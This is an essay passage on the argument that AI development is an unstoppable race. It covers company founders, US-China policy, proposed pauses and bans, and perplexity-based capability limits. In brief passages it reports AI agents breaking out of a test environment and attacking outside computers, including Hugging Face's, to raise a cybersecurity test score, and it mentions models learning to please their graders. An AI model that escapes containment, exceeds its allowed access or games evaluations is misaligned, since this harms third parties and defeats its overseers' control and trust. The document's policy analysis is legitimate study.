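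Efforts to hold back AI may also have to meet a higher standard of success. Korzekwa observed that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount that people built. Someone worried about nuclear waste would consider two power stations about twice as bad as one, so rules that prevented half of the stations would remove about half of the problem. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, rules that stopped nine projects out of ten might achieve very little beyond delay. The spread of nuclear weapons to ten states counts as a partial success for arms control, but a similar spread of such AI would be a failure.

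A permanent worldwide ban on superhuman AI would therefore have to withstand stronger commercial incentives than any of these technologies offered, with less room for error. A temporary ban has better precedents. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 needed only seven months to agree on how to resume it.

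## The race argument in AI companies and governments

In 2000 the build-first argument was the strategy of a non-profit that hoped to raise a few hundred thousand dollars. Since then, founders of some of the world's most valuable companies and officials in Washington have made versions of it. In some cases emails, investments or the founders' own accounts connect them to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil or the two men's associates. In others the only evidence of a connection is that the arguments are similar, which proves little, because anyone with a rival can think of the argument independently.

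### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to LittleSis, a website that maps connections between powerful people, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel and won his backing at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also donated to Yudkowsky's institute, invested as well. In a comment on the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund missed the first round and ended up with only about 1 per cent of the company.

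Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001 had convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He therefore expected human-level AI by about 2028. In 2011, a year after helping to start a company to build human-level AI, he told readers of LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century.

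DeepMind therefore got money, contacts and a forecast from the futurists. The build-first argument is harder to trace to them. DeepMind's founders said they wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, an ambition that would make sense even if they had no rivals. Their strategies are linked only by a resemblance, in that both groups thought AI was dangerous and set out to build it.

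Hassabis now often talks about rivals. At a June 2026 event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said AI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories. He also thought that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity".

### OpenAI

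Google bought DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* both reproduce Altman's email, which came out in a later lawsuit between the two men.

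Altman stated the inevitability claim, the futility argument and the build-first argument in three sentences and gave no reasons for any of them. He mentioned no trend in computing and did not say what was wrong with Google. Musk had his own objection to Google. He had quarrelled with its co-founder, Larry Page, who by Musk's account called him a "specieist" for preferring human beings to the digital minds that might replace them.

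The plan Altman sent in June was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Five people would decide when it was unclear what would be good for the world, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. The public announcement that December was milder. It said nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In 2018 OpenAI added a promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Few versions of the build-first argument include such a promise.

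The evidence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI is better than the evidence for DeepMind. A reader commenting on the emails noted that Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and had each met him at least once in 2015. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". This is a founder's own testimony, although he was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted companies like OpenAI shut down. Yudkowsky may also have persuaded him only that AGI was possible and important.

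The next companies were founded out of distrust of the previous ones. In 2017 OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, but objected that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk himself become a dictator. Musk left in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. Several researchers alarmed at OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic.

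Each group had a plausible complaint about the one before it, and each added a competitor. One reader of the emails concluded that the founders had made things much worse by joining an arms race in order to steer it. That is hard to establish because nobody knows how carefully Google would have proceeded alone. But OpenAI entered early, when DeepMind had few serious rivals, and in the race models an early entrant can add far more danger than a late one.

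### Anthropic and Amodei's case against stopping

Anthropic has published two main reasons for building frontier models, the most capable models of their time. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, it argued that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human ability, so researchers need such systems to study them. In January 2026, it published a constitution setting out the values it wants its Claude models to have. There it calls its position a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure.

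The research reason could hold even if AI were easy to stop, but the bet depends on AI being hard to stop, and the word "if" leaves that main premise open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for the premise in an essay published on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the last few years had made it clear that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He thought its creation had been "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or arguably since people learned to control fire. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, because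 the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a promise to do so.

Amodei also relied on a curve. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, and he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do. He wrote that if the exponential continued, which he said was not certain, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He based this timing on the curve, but he argued that nobody could prevent the outcome because of competition.

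The premise about companies is well supported, as the chip industry's history suggests. The remark about fire does not count against a delay, because people controlled fire for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built a computer. The lack of a means of enforcement is an institutional problem, which governments could try to fix.

Amodei's proposal also partly undercuts his conclusion. He wanted democracies to deny authoritarian states advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. Suppose democratic companies are two years from powerful AI and their nearest authoritarian rival is three. If chip controls delay the rival by two years, the democracies can take four years instead of two and still finish a year ahead. Amodei called this a "slight moderation", but in this example it would be large. It would require a law binding all the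 democratic companies, which he supported. He complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures. Eight months later he called for a slowdown.

Amodei quoted Bill Joy at length on the power that new technologies might give to small groups, and took the title of his chapter on terrorism from Joy's essay. This is documentary evidence that his argument descends from the debate of 2000, though he adopted Joy's fears and left out Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies. He also called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", but did not consider whether the belief that nobody can stop AI might also be self-fulfilling.

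His co-founder Jack Clark made the condition explicit. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech to people who work on AI, Clark (2025) said that scaling laws had "delivered on their promise" and that he saw no technical obstacles ahead "as long as we give it the resources it needs". He expected spending on AI training infrastructure to rise from tens of billions of dollars in 2025 to hundreds of billions in 2026. He compared developing AI to growing something. People decide whether to water what they grow, and Clark thought the rest of the world deserved a vote on AI's development.

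### "Situational Awareness" and the move to states

The most influential account of the race between states is "Situational Awareness", a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He began with two trends. The computing power that went into the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and better algorithms added about the same again, for a combined gain of tenfold a year and 10,000-fold in four years. Between 2019 and 2023, he wrote, OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschool child to that of a clever high-school student. He argued that a second jump of that size would produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027, and that believing this required only believing in straight lines on a graph.

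Aschenbrenner expected such machines to automate AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. This projected acceleration raised the stakes of the race, because if ten years of progress fit into one, a country with a six-month lead is five years ahead at the ordinary pace. He concluded that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage and that, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him, "the free world's very survival is at stake".

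Kurzweil thought nobody could stop the trend itself, whereas Aschenbrenner thought nobody could stop the Chinese Communist Party once it "woke up" to AGI, and he used the curve to estimate how long Americans had. He expected the trend to slow around the end of the decade, because spending cannot keep multiplying once a single cluster of computers costs a trillion dollars, and he urged the United States to make that investment while it could. Like Yudkowsky, who had wanted to protect Moore's law by creating demand for fast chips, he recommended paying for the trend on which his forecast relied. He then started an investment fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

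Aschenbrenner gave safety as a reason to race. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on making the AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) found it unclear how this would work. China would have to refrain from a preventive war while it watched the United States pull ahead, and then either accept American terms or let itself be disarmed without intolerable losses. The United States would also have to want a safety regime once it no longer needed anyone else's agreement. A government has to believe its lead is secure before it will give up any of it, and one that has raced out of fear of its rival is unlikely to believe that.

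Aschenbrenner came from OpenAI, and his ideas of an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage for whoever reaches it first go back through Bostrom to Good and Vinge. The fear of China has a separate origin. According to Transformer, it took hold among American technology and defence companies in 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

OpenAI has used the race argument about both a rival company and a rival country. In Altman's 2015 email, the rival was Google. To explain why OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government, he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". By the time of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI had written on its website that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain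 the global leader in AI", just before stating its mission to benefit all of humanity.

### What the two governments have said

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the statement that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues.

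American officials have disagreed about what the race is for. Several of President Biden's advisers believed that AGI might come suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Some of Trump's advisers rejected that premise. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought winning meant that the world ran on American technology. The administration has accordingly allowed Nvidia to sell China fairly advanced chips under certain conditions. Competition for market share has no end point and leaves room for a runner-up, so it offers no reason to accept a risk of catastrophe. Officials still call both contests a race, and they have used the word to justify both withholding chips and selling them.

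By contrast, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry to support the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the country to very little. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Three days after the American plan came out, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

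### Whether the race exists

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned about this language before most governments used it. Their 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the dangers of talking about a race from those of actually having one. A real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and could increase the risk of conflict. Even if nobody was racing yet, talk of a race could start one and could crowd out discussion of how to govern the technology. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that encouraged collaboration.

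By 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh had concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The full title of his article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* adds "but U.S. companies are". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

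His evidence comes mostly from what China's government has published and funded. Beijing has made no concerted attempt to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues add that neither side has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

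Other critics have looked at who gains from the race argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal study, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that states should minimize regulation because outrunning the adversary matters most. An article in Transformer gives examples of companies appealing to competition with China. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with it to justify every request, including looser copyright rules. The article also discloses an interest of its own, since Transformer's main funder paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip controls.

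jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, an essay on Substack, takes apart the inevitability claim that companies make to investors and the public. It runs together three thoughts: nobody can stop AI, nobody should stop it, and everyone should build it as fast as they can. Death is also inevitable, the essay points out, and only a monster would conclude that people should spread it as fast as possible. Policy groups such as the AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, which calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments", and AlgorithmWatch object that treating AGI as destiny makes questions about corporate accountability or energy use look minor. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a similar complaint about warnings of extinction, so the criticism falls on people who want to slow AI as well as on those who want to win.

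A company's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. Chip makers gained from Moore's law, for example, and chips did improve. A stronger objection to the race argument is that it fits Chinese policy poorly.

Belief in a race with China can still affect policy. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that the United States leaves the race between its companies unregulated largely because of the race with China, and that controlling the companies would therefore require an agreement between the two countries. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for China. Both could be right, since legislators who believe in a race with China will hesitate to regulate even if China isn't racing.

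### The case for taking the rival seriously

People who defend the race argument reply that they can judge China's intentions by what it builds rather than by its speeches. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said it proved that the race was "very competitive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Published plans are also weak evidence about secret ones, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. A country that wants AI only for its factories will buy many of the same chips and train many of the same engineers as one that wants superintelligence, so it could change its goal quickly.

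This is a good reply to the view that China is out of the contest altogether, but it gives weaker support to the claim that China would carry on if the United States stopped. A government might spend the same amount because it is determined to win or because it is afraid of being left behind, so investment shows only that a country wants the technology while others are developing it. The reply also supports the case for an agreement, because if outsiders can see a rival's data centres and chip purchases well enough to know that it is racing, they could see much of what it did after promising to stop.

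The other half of the defence is that a side that slows down alone loses ground. How much it loses depends on how far the follower relies on the leader. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and slow down by a year. If Chinese companies make all their progress independently, they finish three months ahead. If they advance only by copying American methods, the Americans keep their nine-month lead. If half of their progress comes from copying, the lead shrinks to three months. In the last two cases, racing harder would also speed up the Chinese companies.

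Rendall and colleagues do not believe that China is racing to superintelligence now, but they worry that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that a race is on. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, makes the same objection to his plan, arguing that measures Americans consider defensive can look aggressive to Beijing. At a conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out, a Chinese participant said that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

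## Treating the pace of AI as a choice: pauses, bans and agreed limits

People who reject the futility argument disagree about how much anyone can choose. Some claim only that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Others think people can slow AI down, and some want governments to ban superhuman AI. In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies began to call for a slower pace, though most want much less than earlier campaigners did.

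### The order in which technologies arrive

Nick Bostrom accepted much of the inevitability claim. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he wrote that people probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he thought they could affect how fast each technology develops, and so which comes first. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to increase work on vaccines, drugs and sensors and delay biological weapons as long as possible.

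Suppose an engineered disease becomes possible in ten years and a defence against it in thirteen, leaving the world exposed for three years. Delaying the disease by one year and getting the defence two years sooner would close the gap, although both technologies would still arrive. So someone who believes that every important technology will eventually exist can still reduce the danger.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They wanted governments and funders to favour technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, protect people against it, or replace it with something less risky. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up defensive technologies in particular, partly because he distrusted the central authority that slowing dangerous ones might require.

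The proposal is hard to apply to AI because the same research often increases both safety and danger. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. This training also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money for more powerful models.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thought that people who feared AI had overlooked an obvious remedy, which was to slow it down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes them as spending more than a decade trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, yet thinking it deluded to try to coordinate the people building dangerous ones. Grace had no firm view on which kinds of slowdown were wise, but she wanted people to start from "probably" and to judge both projects by the same standard of ambition.

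She replied that people who make the futility argument treat any force above zero as unlimited, counting a delay that cannot last forever as no delay and calling a regulation worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back, and added that economic pressure is often weak even when nobody resists it. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

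Grace also thought that coordination could take much more ordinary forms than a world government. Almost everybody avoids eating sand because it does them no good, and no treaty is needed. If a powerful AI would probably kill its builders, accurate information might be enough to deter most of them. Governments could also adopt similar rules independently, since each has reason to fear losing power to machines. But voluntary restraint works only if builders believe the danger is large. A company that sees a small risk and an enormous profit has a reason to continue, so somebody else has to restrain it.

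To examine the race with rivals, she modified a simple arms race. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's possessions, worth 10. She then supposed that building might also destroy everything both players own. If d is the probability of that disaster, the payoffs to one player are:

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20d | −1 − 10d |
| Abstain | 0 | −10 |

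If d is below 45 per cent, building is always better. Between 45 and 90 per cent, each player should do what the other does. Above 90 per cent, neither should build, even if the other does. Grace used a d of 50 per cent, which puts the players in the middle range, in a situation much like the trust dilemma between the United States and China. She stressed that her numbers were invented. If a disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent.

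In a more detailed model, each player divides its effort between safety and speed. Grace chose numbers that seem to favour racing. An unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of leaving the world stuck with a mediocre outcome. The rival ignores safety, and has a 5 per cent chance of wasting a success that the careful player would have used well. Even so, if the rival benefits from half of the careful player's safety work, the careful player does best to put everything into safety and lose the race. This roughly halves the 14 per cent chance of a bad outcome, a gain of 7 percentage points, while giving up an even chance of winning loses about 2.5 points. However, a careless rival might not use the safety research.

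Grace also questioned who "we" are when people say that we can't slow down because China would race ahead. If China is the only reason the United States won't accept limits, she argued, then China is in an excellent position to propose them. She had written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia for a survey. About a hundred replied, and she found them much like their American colleagues.

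Some researchers think a pause would make progress more abrupt, because chips would keep improving and developers would make a sudden jump when it ended. This objection, also on her list, is harder to dismiss than futility. At the threefold yearly growth that Aschenbrenner estimated, the computing power used for the best models rises ninefold in two years. If a two-year pause stops spending from growing while the price of computing halves, developers can resume with twice as much computing power, rather than nine times as much. But if they keep building data centres during the pause, most of the ninefold increase could arrive at once. A pause on training alone is therefore riskier than one that also covers data-centre construction.

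### The six-month pause letter

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter that Kurzweil declined to sign. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for a government moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who set up his own AI company the same month.

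Nobody adopted the pause, and developers went on to train models much more powerful than GPT-4, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records. This is only weak evidence that a pause was impossible, because no government tried to impose one and the companies had not agreed to stop together.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) later gave a different reason for rejecting the six-month pause. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about laboratory research, but governments could have used those six months to work on inspection methods and legal powers. He now wants both, and neither requires a powerful model.

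### Yudkowsky's reversal and the proposed bans

Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week after it appeared, he published an article in *Time* magazine calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and international tracking of the chips. He wrote that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

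In 2001 he had argued that a ban would fail because falling prices would bring AI within reach of a lone hacker. He now proposed lowering the ceiling over time as better methods reduced the computing power needed to train a given model. If that requirement falls to a third each year, a ceiling that starts at 100,000 chips has to fall to about 400 within five years to keep anyone from training the same model. The inspectors' work would therefore grow, unless the halt also slowed research on better methods.

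*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, because developers train such systems without specifying their goals line by line, and the resulting goals are unlikely to be the intended ones. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested requiring international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and banning the publication of research on more efficient AI methods.

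Yudkowsky reversed his position but kept some of his early reasoning. In 2000 he assumed that in any large group at least one person would do what he feared, and concluded that he should build first. He still thinks one builder is enough to cause a catastrophe, but he no longer believes any builder can make the machine safe, so he now wants a ban that covers everyone. People who expect careful developers to succeed most of the time will disagree, since in their view a permanent halt would give up great benefits to avoid a smaller risk.

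In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent of people agreed and 5 per cent preferred the existing situation.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill's terms would cover existing systems. Any ban that has to take effect before the banned system exists faces this difficulty. In November,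 Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, his priority for the next Congress.

### The option to buy time

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked outside computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training and that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

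On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that AI research carried out by AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement, which Clark reproduced in full in *Import AI 467*, says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

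The list began with 1,134 names, nearly half from Anthropic. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it had passed 1,200 by the next day. Notebookcheck names Amodei, his co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, among the signatories. Shane Legg, an early believer in Kurzweil's trend, also signed, so people who expect the trend to continue can evidently still want the means to slow it.

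Pachocki went further in September. He wrote that no laboratory had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

The same month, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators in each company with employee-level access, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where compliance could be verified. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But in November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI that improves AI.

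### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They gave human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. In 2015, by contrast, Altman thought that almost certainly nobody could stop AI. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

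Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Developers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss.

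Yudkowsky's fixed ceiling on chips allows better models when researchers find more efficient methods. A limit on perplexity avoids this problem because perplexity measures the result. A METR employee made a similar point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Four days later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He considered pretraining loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A limit on loss would therefore push companies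 towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, including models that learn to please whatever grades them.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this loophole from models that anyone can download. At a given perplexity, these models' capability scores rose about half as fast as the scores of the best of them overall. If companies under a limit slowed by the same proportion, 12 months of progress would take about 23 months, with a statistical uncertainty range of 16 to 34. The delay could be shorter, because companies that had to improve their models in other ways would probably find more ways to do it. Pachocki's proposal also allows limits based on other measurements, which would help if they covered the finished model.

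### Giving up one capability

The Chinese company Moonshot chose a much narrower kind of restraint. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This is fine-grained relinquishment in Kurzweil's sense, but it also leaves people who test their own systems for weaknesses with a less capable tool.

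The benefit was limited too. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. It later made the model available for download, and users may be able to restore some of the missing skill with further training. Even so, competition with American companies did not prevent a Chinese developer from accepting a lower score to limit misuse.

### Verification, rivals and the law

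An agreement to slow down needs a way to check that everyone has complied. In June 2026, Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads Anthropic's research institute, said that developers would have to confirm that their rivals had stopped or slowed and that nobody was secretly using the agreement to get ahead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not the perplexity of a model. Evaluators inside a company can see much more, though they may miss a project that managers hide from them. American evaluators also have no access to Chinese laboratories.

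The Trump administration has cited China as a reason not to pause AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury as saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Amodei proposes restricting China's supply of chips while seeking an agreement on safety. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. But a lead allows only a limited delay, so a longer slowdown needs Chinese participation.

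Even among American companies, an agreement to release better AI more slowly could run into antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

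Companies can reduce the legal risk by deciding separately, and the proposal for limits on perplexity would let each company adopt them individually. But companies can more easily abandon separate decisions when a rival speeds up. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would make a private agreement unnecessary and would bind companies that did not want to join one.

The suspicion that incumbents benefit is harder to settle. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also denied that anything about AI's future was inevitable, because regulation changes which uses make money, and concluded that the industry should not regulate itself.

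Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on the rule. Suppose one company is six months ahead. If everyone works at half speed, its rival needs twelve months to close the gap. If everyone has to stop at the same level of capability for a year, the rival catches up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes any rule that would shield companies from lawsuits. An incumbent seeking protection would be unlikely to take either position. But Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying at the front, and could set a good example from second place.

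### What companies and governments have carried out

No government has enacted a ban, and no group of companies has set a common limit. Most measures in force are small ones that a company can take alone. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which by its own account had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

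Governments have done more to oversee AI development than to limit its pace. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

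The only limit on the pace of AI development so far is one Anthropic set for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he called the 14 days wholly inadequate and supposed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous AI.

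Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. At 60 to 90 days each, they add up to 12 to 18 months, which falls within the year or two that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models would continue the research during each wait.
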